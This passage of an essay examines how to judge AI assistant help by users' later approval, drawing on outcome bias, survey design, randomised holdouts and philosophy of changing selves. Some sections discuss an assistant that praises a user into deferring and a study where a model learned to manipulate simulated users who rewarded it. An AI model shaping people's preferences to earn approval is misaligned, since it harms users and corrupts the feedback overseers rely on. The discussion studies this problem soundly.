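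### A mode for long-term well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI companies to offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for people's long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think along with them or challenge them, and they could still overrule it. Days or weeks later, the company would ask willing users about things such as regret and progress towards their goals.

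The researchers describe a user who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages are a sign of romantic interest. Each time, the assistant says the other person is probably just busy. Over several weeks, this reassurance can delay an honest look at the situation. Rating replies one at a time would miss the problem, because no single reply is wrong. The researchers would like training to compare whole series of conversations, and to favour those that leave the user seeing the situation clearly over those that leave the user wishing they had seen it sooner.

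This is the most expensive training signal the paper discusses, because somebody has to collect the outcomes. A cheaper one comes from a model that learns to predict how a series of conversations will end from its early part, though it would still need some real endings to learn from. The paper argues for such a mode but reports no trial of one.

### What the later self can get wrong

The most serious weakness of asking again later is that people may still not know they were harmed. The Claude users who never noticed their false beliefs, and the Turkish students who seemed unaware of their exam loss, would probably have given the same answers a month later. The best response is to tell people what they can't see, such as how a control group did or what a doctor thinks of the advice, before asking them again. This works only where someone has collected that information, and it means people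 are judging other people's evidence.

People also judge good advice more harshly when it happens to turn out badly. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five experiments in which students judged decisions that other people had made under uncertainty. In one, a doctor recommended an operation to a man with heart trouble. The operation kills 8 percent of patients but otherwise relieves pain and adds years of life. Students rated the thinking behind such decisions as better when things had turned out well, though they knew everything the decision-maker had known. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

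Luck matters less if a developer averages many people's ratings. Suppose one kind of advice works out for 80 people in 100 and another for 70. Even if everyone judges only by results, the better advice gets more approval.

Averaging people's later ratings fails when the bad outcome is rare and severe, just as averaging thumbs-ups does. Suppose 100 people ask about a headache, and one of them has a bleed in the brain. If the assistant sends them all to hospital, 99 lose an evening for nothing and may well resent it. If it tells them all to rest, 99 are content and one dies. Counting approvals would favour telling everyone to rest. Dworkin's example of a driver who won't fasten his seat belt has the same problem. Dworkin predicts that after a serious accident the driver would admit that the belt had not been so inconvenient. But most drivers never have a serious accident, and they could look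 back on thousands of safe journeys and conclude that the belt was a nuisance.

One remedy is to tell people the odds when asking them, so that the 99 know what the trip to hospital was for. Baron and Hershey's students knew the odds and were still swayed by the outcome, so this will at best reduce the bias. For rare, grave harms, a developer needs to count the harms directly.

Memory is another source of error. In a 1996 study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, 154 patients having a colonoscopy and 133 having treatment for kidney stones rated their pain every minute. Afterwards, their judgements of the total pain reflected the worst moment and the last three minutes, but hardly reflected the length of the procedure, although colonoscopies ranged from four minutes to more than an hour. In a later trial, Redelmeier and colleagues gave some patients a few extra minutes of mild discomfort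 at the end, and these patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant.

A conversation with an assistant could leave a similarly distorted memory. An hour of muddle that ends in one neat answer may be remembered as better than an hour of steady progress. BITE reduced this problem by showing people the original exchange and, where possible, a summary of what they looked at after it. Chwang replies more generally that people also agree to things beforehand because they picture the future too cheerfully, and nobody concludes from this that advance consent is worthless.

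A later rating can also miss a benefit that the person has forgotten. If an assistant comforts a woman through a bad night and she has forgotten it by spring, the comfort was still real. A rating given that night is the better record of it, so a later rating should supplement the first one, not replace it.

Follow-up surveys can also mislead when some people are more likely to reply than others. Suppose 1,000 people follow an assistant's advice, and 800 are glad while 200 regret it. If a tenth of the satisfied people reply but only a twentieth of the others do, the company hears from 80 and 10, and concludes that 11 percent had regrets when the true figure is 20. Angry people may instead be more likely to reply, in which case the company would overestimate regret. A company can avoid much of this error by following up thoroughly with a small random sample instead of inviting everyone. Luettgau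 and colleagues heard back from nearly all of their British participants, though those people had signed up for a study. BITE's 71 follow-ups out of 182 don't show how willing people were to reply, because the extension asked only when it found a matching email.

### When is "later"?

Any date for the second question is partly arbitrary, and the answer may depend on it. The man may feel vindicated the day after the wedding, ashamed at Christmas, and vindicated again when his sister tells the story her way. Chwang discusses this kind of vacillation and finds no easy solution. Neither the person's first opinion after the event nor their last will always be the right one to use. He mentions the philosopher Joel Feinberg's proposal that the most voluntary decision should count, which would favour the view someone holds when calm, sober and well informed. That rules out some moments, such as the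 middle of a row, but still leaves many to choose from.

The date for asking again can depend on the kind of help. Someone who booked a trip can judge the plan once she is home. Someone who sent a difficult message can judge it after getting a reply and perhaps living with it for a few weeks. A student can judge a tutor after taking an exam without the tutor's help. A developer should set the date before seeing any answers, because otherwise it could pick the date that makes the assistant look best.

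Asking people again later works poorly for slow outcomes. A person may need five years to know whether a change of career was wise, and by then the assistant that recommended it will have been replaced several times. BITE's average delay of 44 hours is too short even for many homework marks to come back. A developer can only use outcomes that arrive soon enough to learn from, so training on later ratings would still favour advice whose benefits come early.

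Asking much later raises another problem, because by then the help may have changed the values of the person judging it.

### Tests and holdouts

Two other methods, the unaided test and the randomised holdout, can show what people don't know when they are asked again later. In a holdout, a company gives a new version or feature to most users, withholds it from a randomly chosen group for some weeks or months, and compares the two groups. Companies already run short tests of this sort. OpenAI ran one on its April 2025 GPT-4o update, but it measured ratings and usage rather than later benefit.

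| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again later | Whether the person thinks the help was worth having | A loss that the person can't see |
| Unaided test | Whether the person gained or lost a skill | Whether the person wanted the skill |
| Randomised holdout | What difference the help made on average | Anything that nobody thought to measure |

The methods work best together. The student's exam gives her a mark, the control group shows what the mark would probably have been otherwise, and only she can say whether the difference matters to her.

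A company can also use a holdout to avoid asking people to judge the help at all. It could randomly assign people who ask for advice about a quarrel to a more approving assistant or a franker one, then ask both groups a month later how things are with the other person. Nobody would have to remember the chat or imagine how things would have gone with different advice, and a bias shared by both groups would largely cancel out. Ibrahim and colleagues did something like this when they asked users of approving and neutral assistants how satisfied they were with their social lives.

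Such comparisons need many people, because one conversation is unlikely to make a large difference to someone's month. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people in each group, and a gap of 0.05 takes about 6,400. Recruiting that many is beyond most university laboratories, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could find enough willing people in a day. It would have to ask them first, since people may reasonably object to being randomly assigned more or less frank advice.

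## When the help has changed the person who judges it

Suppose a woman of thirty starts asking an assistant about decisions she has always made herself, such as which flat to rent and how to answer her manager. Two years later she also asks it which friends to see at the weekend, and she usually does what it suggests. The suggestions are sensible, and it has never lied to her. At thirty she was proud of running her own life and would have disliked the idea of living like this, but now she finds it restful and says she is glad she began.

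The help succeeded by the standard of retrospective endorsement, because she approves of it and knows how it turned out. But two years of help may have produced the tastes she now judges it by. A randomised holdout wouldn't remove this problem. It might show that people who use the assistant become happier to hand over decisions than people who don't, and each group might still approve of its own way of living.

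Shifts of this kind happen, at least on a small scale. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used the approving assistant ended up somewhat keener on AI advice, relative to advice from friends and family, than people who used the neutral one. Philosophers worked on the problem long before chatbots existed, mostly with examples about children, careers and political ideals.

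### Gladness that comes from attachment

People often make a decision by imagining how they will feel about it later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes concluding that she should work on a paper rather than go to a film, because she could tell she would be glad the next day that she had. That seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can reason in the same way. It doesn't follow that she should have a baby now, even though she knows she will love the child and won't wish she had waited.

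Harman rejects the obvious explanation that the young mother's later gladness is a mistake. The mother can admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world with this child in it. Her love for the child gives her a reason for that preference at twenty that she didn't have at fourteen, before the child existed.

The principle Harman denies is, roughly, that you should prefer something now if you can foresee that you will reasonably prefer it later, when you will be no worse informed and no worse a judge. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, so a better-informed later self is a kind of expert. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom you love, and that changes.

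The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would love the child she had later. If gladness showed which choice was right, it would show both that she should have the baby now and that she should wait.

Harman still thinks that later gladness is usually good evidence that a choice was the better one, because that is mostly why people are glad of it. But she lists four facts that cancel this evidence: the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love for someone, or come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

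The last of these may apply to the woman with the assistant, who at thirty-two can hardly recognise the person who used to lie awake over a tenancy agreement. Love can also affect how she judges the advice. Suppose the assistant recommended a job in another city, and she met her partner there. She will be glad she went even if the job was poor and the advice careless. A developer would learn very little about the advice by asking whether she would undo the move, because that would mean losing her partner. It would be better to ask about what the advice was meant to get right, such as the pay and the work.

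Harman's most disputed example concerns parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a device that would let the child understand speech. Deaf adults are often glad that they grew up as they did, and so are their parents. Harman thinks this gladness is entirely reasonable but doesn't show that parents should decline the implant. She also holds that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, a claim she acknowledges is controversial and some deaf advocates reject. Her point about gladness depends only on the weaker claim that the parents' future gladness doesn't oblige them to prefer deafness for their baby now.

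### Wants that shrink to fit

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster asked why a society should try to satisfy people's wants if those wants have already shrunk to what people can get. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has shifted to fit what someone has or has become.

Elster objected to the way such wants arise. The fox stops wanting the grapes without tasting them, because something in him shifts to spare him frustration, and he doesn't notice the change. Elster distinguished this from learning through experience, and from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

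The woman's contentment could have come about in any of these ways. It may be sour grapes, if she is so out of practice that choosing a flat alone frightens her and she tells herself that choosing is overrated. She may have decided, after some thought, that she would rather spend her evenings playing the cello than comparing tenancy agreements. Or she may have learned that most of the decisions she used to agonise over made little difference.

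Bringing back the old options can help show whether a preference came from learning or from habit. If someone moves from the country to the city and learns that city life suits her, she should still prefer it after moving back. If she had merely got used to the city, she will probably come to prefer the country again. The woman who hands over her decisions could try making them herself again for a few months. A few days would be too short, because at first she would mostly notice how rusty she was, like the South Korean users who went four days without their chatbots. If she became competent again and still preferred to hand decisions over, sour grapes would be an unlikely explanation.

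The idea is easy to misuse, because anyone who dislikes another person's way of life can say that the person has merely adapted to it. Harman mentions a paper in which the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes criticised people for dismissing deaf people's gladness about being deaf as sour grapes, and agrees that the gladness isn't misguided. A critic of AI might likewise assume that nobody could really want to leave decisions to a machine, although some Claude users seem to want that. To call a preference adaptive, the critic needs evidence of how it arose, which disapproval doesn't provide.

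### Approval that the help itself produced

Philosophers who thought later consent could justify interfering with someone had to deal with a loophole. The person interfering could do anything, provided he also made sure the victim would agree afterwards.

Carter (1974) closed the loophole with a proviso in *A justification of paternalism*, the thesis she wrote before her better-known article. She argued that consent before or after the event is enough unless someone has gained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or the person gives it only because of missing information or a logical error. The student who doesn't know how her classmates did is missing information, and someone can fix that by telling her. Warping is harder to fix, because a person with warped preferences may know all the facts and reason correctly.

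It is also hard to define which influences disqualify a person's later approval. Chwang compares brainwashing with bringing up children, because parents restrict their children and also teach them the values by which they later approve of the restrictions. If every influence on the judge disqualified the judgement, nobody could endorse their own education. Chwang thinks the difference is that brainwashing causes approval by skipping the person's reasoning, whereas a man pulled back from an unsafe bridge uses his own reasoning when he later agrees that this was right. Chwang admits that he leaves the details vague.

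If brainwashing has reversed someone's opinion, he adds, the earlier opinion should surely count for more. The woman had an opinion at thirty, so that opinion carries some weight. This reasoning doesn't help with someone who has consulted an assistant since she was eleven and never formed a view about deciding alone. Chwang sees the same difficulty with children who grow up in a cult.

The woman's case falls between brainwashing and good reasoning. Nobody pressured her, and she could have stopped on any day, but she didn't reason her way to her present view either. Each question she asked saved her a little trouble, and her view formed through habit. People acquire most of their tastes this way, including a taste for coffee. If habit counts as warping, then nearly every preference is warped. If it doesn't, Carter's proviso permits most of what an ordinary assistant is likely to do to someone.

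A flattering assistant is easier to classify. If it called her wise each time she handed over a decision and turned cool when she made one herself, it would be training her to defer through approval that had little to do with whether deferring was good for her.

### Choosing a self one has not yet been

Asking her at thirty, before anything had changed, may not have worked for the developer either. L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why. Paul imagines having the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that it is wonderful and that nobody who is still human can understand why. A person deciding whether to join them has no experience of being a vampire to consult.

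Paul distinguishes experiences that teach a person something she couldn't have learned otherwise from experiences that change her deepest preferences and priorities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains the first kind with Paul's example of durian, a strong-smelling fruit. Someone who has never eaten it can't know from other people's descriptions what it tastes like or how much she will value the taste. Paul argues that having a first child can change a person in both ways.

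This is a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, under which people should estimate how good each outcome would be for them, multiply by its probability, and pick the option with the highest total. A person can't estimate the value of an outcome she can't imagine. Even if she could, she wouldn't know whether to use her present preferences or the ones she would acquire. Paul suggests deciding partly by asking whether one wants to discover what the new life and new self would be like, which she calls choosing for the sake of revelation.

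Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that people can imagine pregnancy and parenthood in advance, and that a woman who couldn't might still decide rationally by relying on what others tell her. She then considers an objection that follows from her earlier work: parents may be unreliable witnesses, because they are glad their children exist and don't realise how little this proves.

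*Choosing to be changed* makes a different criticism of Paul, that someone who decides only out of curiosity about what an experience is like ignores moral reasons and her practical identity, roughly the commitments by which she understands herself. For example, a mother whose small children depend on her judgement has a reason to keep using it, however curious she is about life without decisions.

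Paul's problem is milder for the woman with the assistant than for the would-be vampire, because most adults once had parents who chose things for them and so have some idea of what that is like. Her main difficulty is that she never faced a choice, since there was no particular day between the ages of thirty and thirty-two when she could be said to have decided. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that many transformative experiences happen gradually and cumulatively.

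A developer could create such a day. After three months, the assistant might tell her that she brought it four decisions in the first month and twenty in the last, and ask whether she wants to continue this way. By then she would know what handing over decisions is like, and she would probably still care enough about her independence to consider the question.

### Whether the earlier self has a claim

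Suppose she had foreseen all this and, at thirty, had told the assistant to refuse if she ever asked it to choose her friends. At thirty-two, sober and well informed, she withdraws the instruction, and the assistant cannot follow both her earlier request and her later one.

Parfit (1984) discusses a similar case in *Reasons and Persons*. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as somebody else. In middle age he does ask her to consent. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older one can't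 release her from it.

Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend may ignore his begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, whereas the landowner's judgement is clear. A clear-headed person can normally release someone from a promise made to him, just as a general who orders a retreat cancels his order to attack, even if the first order told the troops to disregard any later one. The wife can consistently refuse only if she thinks of the young man and the older one as, in some sense, different selves.

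Parfit thinks this way of talking can be reasonable. On his view, what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and character, and this connection usually weakens over decades. He concludes that it isn't irrational to care less about oneself in forty years than about oneself tomorrow, if the reason is the weaker connection and not merely the distance in time.

A student who asks for hints in September and demands answers in November is like the smoker, because she still wants to learn but gives in to temptation. The woman with the assistant is more like the landowner, because she no longer wants what she once did.

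Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out an awkward consequence of Parfit's conclusion. If the landowner is a different self from the young socialist, he can't release the wife from her promise. But by the same reasoning, the young socialist can't give away land that a different self will inherit, because nobody can make a promise that binds someone else. The wife will also have changed in twenty years, so perhaps she isn't the self who promised. Beck even suggests that, if losing his ideals amounts to a death, she is the young man's widow and not the older man's wife. And since the husband keeps many of his memories and traits, he presumably keeps some right to release her.

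The woman's old instruction is therefore weak as a command. If she is still the same person, her latest instruction replaces it, and if she isn't, her thirty-year-old self had no authority over how someone else spends her weekends. Two years is also too short for Parfit's language of successive selves to fit her easily. Still, the old instruction is good evidence of what she once cared about, and it gives the assistant a reason to remind her of it and ask whether she is sure.

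Parfit's view also protects later selves from earlier ones. He writes that future selves have no vote, and that a boy who starts smoking without caring what happens to him in fifty years treats his older self somewhat like a stranger. Parfit thinks this kind of great imprudence is morally wrong. The woman may be content at thirty-two, but if she lets her judgement lapse for convenience, the harm may fall on her sixty-year-old self, who has to make a hard decision about her own medical treatment.

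### Counting several selves at once

One could count the preferences of all of a person's selves instead of choosing which self to follow. In "Prudence for Changing Selves" (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist considers someone who will prefer to be single if he marries and to be married if he stays single. Bykvist argues that the prudent choice depends on how you would feel about each life while leading it, not on how you would feel about it while leading another.

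Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that a person should combine the values of her past, present and future selves in a weighted average. One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and as a conservation officer. She now values self-direction more than conformity, which favours conservation work. But people tend to absorb the values of their jobs, so if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more.

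The woman with the assistant is in much the same position. The table gives invented scores out of ten for how good each life seems to each version of her.

| Who judges | Keeping her own decisions | Leaving them to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The woman at thirty | 8 | 3 |
| Her later self, if she keeps deciding | 6 | 4 |
| Her later self, if she stops | 2 | 9 |

Each later self prefers the life she has, as Harman would expect. On a simple version of Bykvist's view, the 4 and the 2 don't count, because each is a judgement on a life that the judge isn't leading. That leaves the 6 and the 9, so on this view she should let the assistant decide.

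A simple version of Pettigrew's method also counts the woman at thirty, since she exists whichever life follows. If she and her later self get equal weight, keeping her own decisions scores (8 + 6)/2 = 7 and giving them up scores (3 + 9)/2 = 6, so she should keep them. If the woman at thirty gets only a quarter of the weight, the scores are 6.5 and 7.5, so she should give them up. The two lives score the same when her weight is three eighths.

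How much weight each self should get is hard to say. If every year of life counts the same, the thirty-year-old's view counts for almost nothing, because she has decades still to live. If a person may care less about selves with whom she has less in common, the thirty-year-old can give less weight to the contented deferrer than to the later self who stays as she is. Pettigrew doesn't claim that reason alone determines one correct set of weights.

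The method also assumes that different selves use the same scale. Someone who has become easy to please might give a 9 while being no more satisfied than an exacting person who gives a 6. Strength of feeling can also mislead. Harman describes Mary, a mother of four who is only just coping. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, but she would be gladder to have had that child than she would ever be to have stopped at four, because love is a stronger feeling than prudence. Mary shouldn't have a fifth child merely because she would be gladder.

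### An assistant that can change the scores

The table treats the scores as fixed, but an assistant might be able to change them. Suppose the woman's later self, without encouragement, would have given a 6 to a life of leaving decisions to the assistant. With a quarter of the weight on the woman at thirty, that life scores 5.25, against 6.5 for keeping her own decisions. Now suppose the assistant praises her whenever she defers, until her later self gives that life a 9. It then scores 7.5 and comes out ahead, because the assistant has changed how she judges her circumstances without improving them.

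In "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues observe that the usual methods of training an AI to do what people want assume that people's preferences stay the same. If the system can influence those preferences, training it to satisfy people can also reward it for making them easier to satisfy, whether or not they would want that. Carroll also worked on the experiment in which a model learned to manipulate the simulated users who rewarded it.

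Carroll and colleagues model the problem mathematically, with an AI whose actions can change what a person wants as well as what the person gets. They then compare eight definitions of success. An AI might aim to satisfy the preferences people start with, the ones they end with, or the ones they would have developed without its influence. Or it might have to leave people better off as judged by every self involved. They argue that each of the eight either risks encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious, so there may be no straightforward solution. Training the AI to look only a short way ahead can reduce its incentive to change people, but this is a partial remedy.

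The woman's case shows why it is difficult to choose which preferences should count. If the assistant aims at the preferences she ends with, it does best by making her love deferring. Holding it to her preferences at thirty protects her from that, but the same rule would stop a tutor from helping a bored pupil to like poetry. We can only guess what she would have preferred without AI, and those preferences would partly reflect her job, her friends and the advertising she saw, none of which has special authority. Requiring every self to agree would rule out her present life, since the thirty-year-old gives it 3 against 8. It would also rule out much education, because pupils usually want to stop at some point.

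### People who want to change

Sometimes a person wants her values to change. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music class because she wants to care more about classical music. She can't yet fully say what is good about it, and if she could, she would hardly need the class. She may have to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony, but she knows chocolate isn't her real reason for listening. Callard calls her real reasons "proleptic", meaning they anticipate a value she only partly grasps.

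Callard's account fills a gap in Paul's by describing gradual change. Paul's would-be vampire either knows what the new life is like or doesn't, while Callard's music student learns a little at a time and gets a better idea at each stage of what she is working towards. When she later loves the music, she can say that her earlier self was trying to get there.

The woman with the assistant can't say that. At thirty she wanted a flat, and had no wish to become someone who hands over her decisions. Another woman might check every choice twenty times, lose sleep before small purchases, and start using an assistant because she wants to learn to let go. If two years later she too happily leaves most decisions to it, her contentment is better evidence than the first woman's that the help was good for her, because she set out to change in this way.

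If a company asked the two women only how they felt now, it might get identical answers. To tell their cases apart, it would have to know what each wanted when she began. Even that isn't conclusive, since people can work towards bad things. A young man who joins a violent sect, for example, may have wanted to become the kind of person it makes him.

### What conditions on the change can rescue

Most of these writers would give a person's later approval much weight only if it met two conditions. The change in her shouldn't come from deception or from pressure that bypasses her reasoning, and she should still approve after she learns how the change came about.

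A company could test the second condition by showing the woman how her questions had grown from four a month to sixty, how often the assistant had praised her for asking, and how the company profits when she uses it more. If this dismayed her, her earlier approval would have depended on not knowing it. If she read all of it and still liked her life, that would be a reason to stop suspecting that the assistant had tricked her into liking it.

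These conditions deal with several of the worst cases. Harman imagines a drug that leads people to make terrible choices and keeps them happy with them. Approval that depends on the drug fails the first condition, and so does the gratitude of someone whom a chatbot has persuaded to believe a conspiracy theory. The fox might lose its contempt for the grapes after an honest account of where that contempt came from. The music student's love of symphonies easily meets the conditions, as does most of what people learn from good teachers.

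But the young mother's approval also meets both conditions, since nobody deceived her and she knows exactly how she came to love her child. Having a baby at fourteen was still a bad idea. An approval that meets both conditions shows that the later self has no complaint of her own, but not that the help was a good choice when she accepted it.

Another problem is that the person who applies the second condition may already have been changed by the help. Harman imagines considering whether to join the army reserves in peacetime. She likes her habit of challenging authority and doesn't mind being what others would call lazy. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value those traits. If she then learned that the army had given her these values, she would probably be grateful for that too. People judge such a change by the values it gave them, so the more thoroughly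 help has changed someone, the more easily it will meet the condition.

The conditions also don't settle which of the two lives in the table is better. A woman who kept making her own decisions and one who gave them up might both know everything relevant and still each prefer her own life. A company could survey a million of each and learn only how strongly they disagreed. It would still have to decide what its assistant should do when a thirty-year-old asks which flat to rent. The assistant could help her choose and, while she still finds it easy to decide for herself, ask how much she wants to keep doing so.
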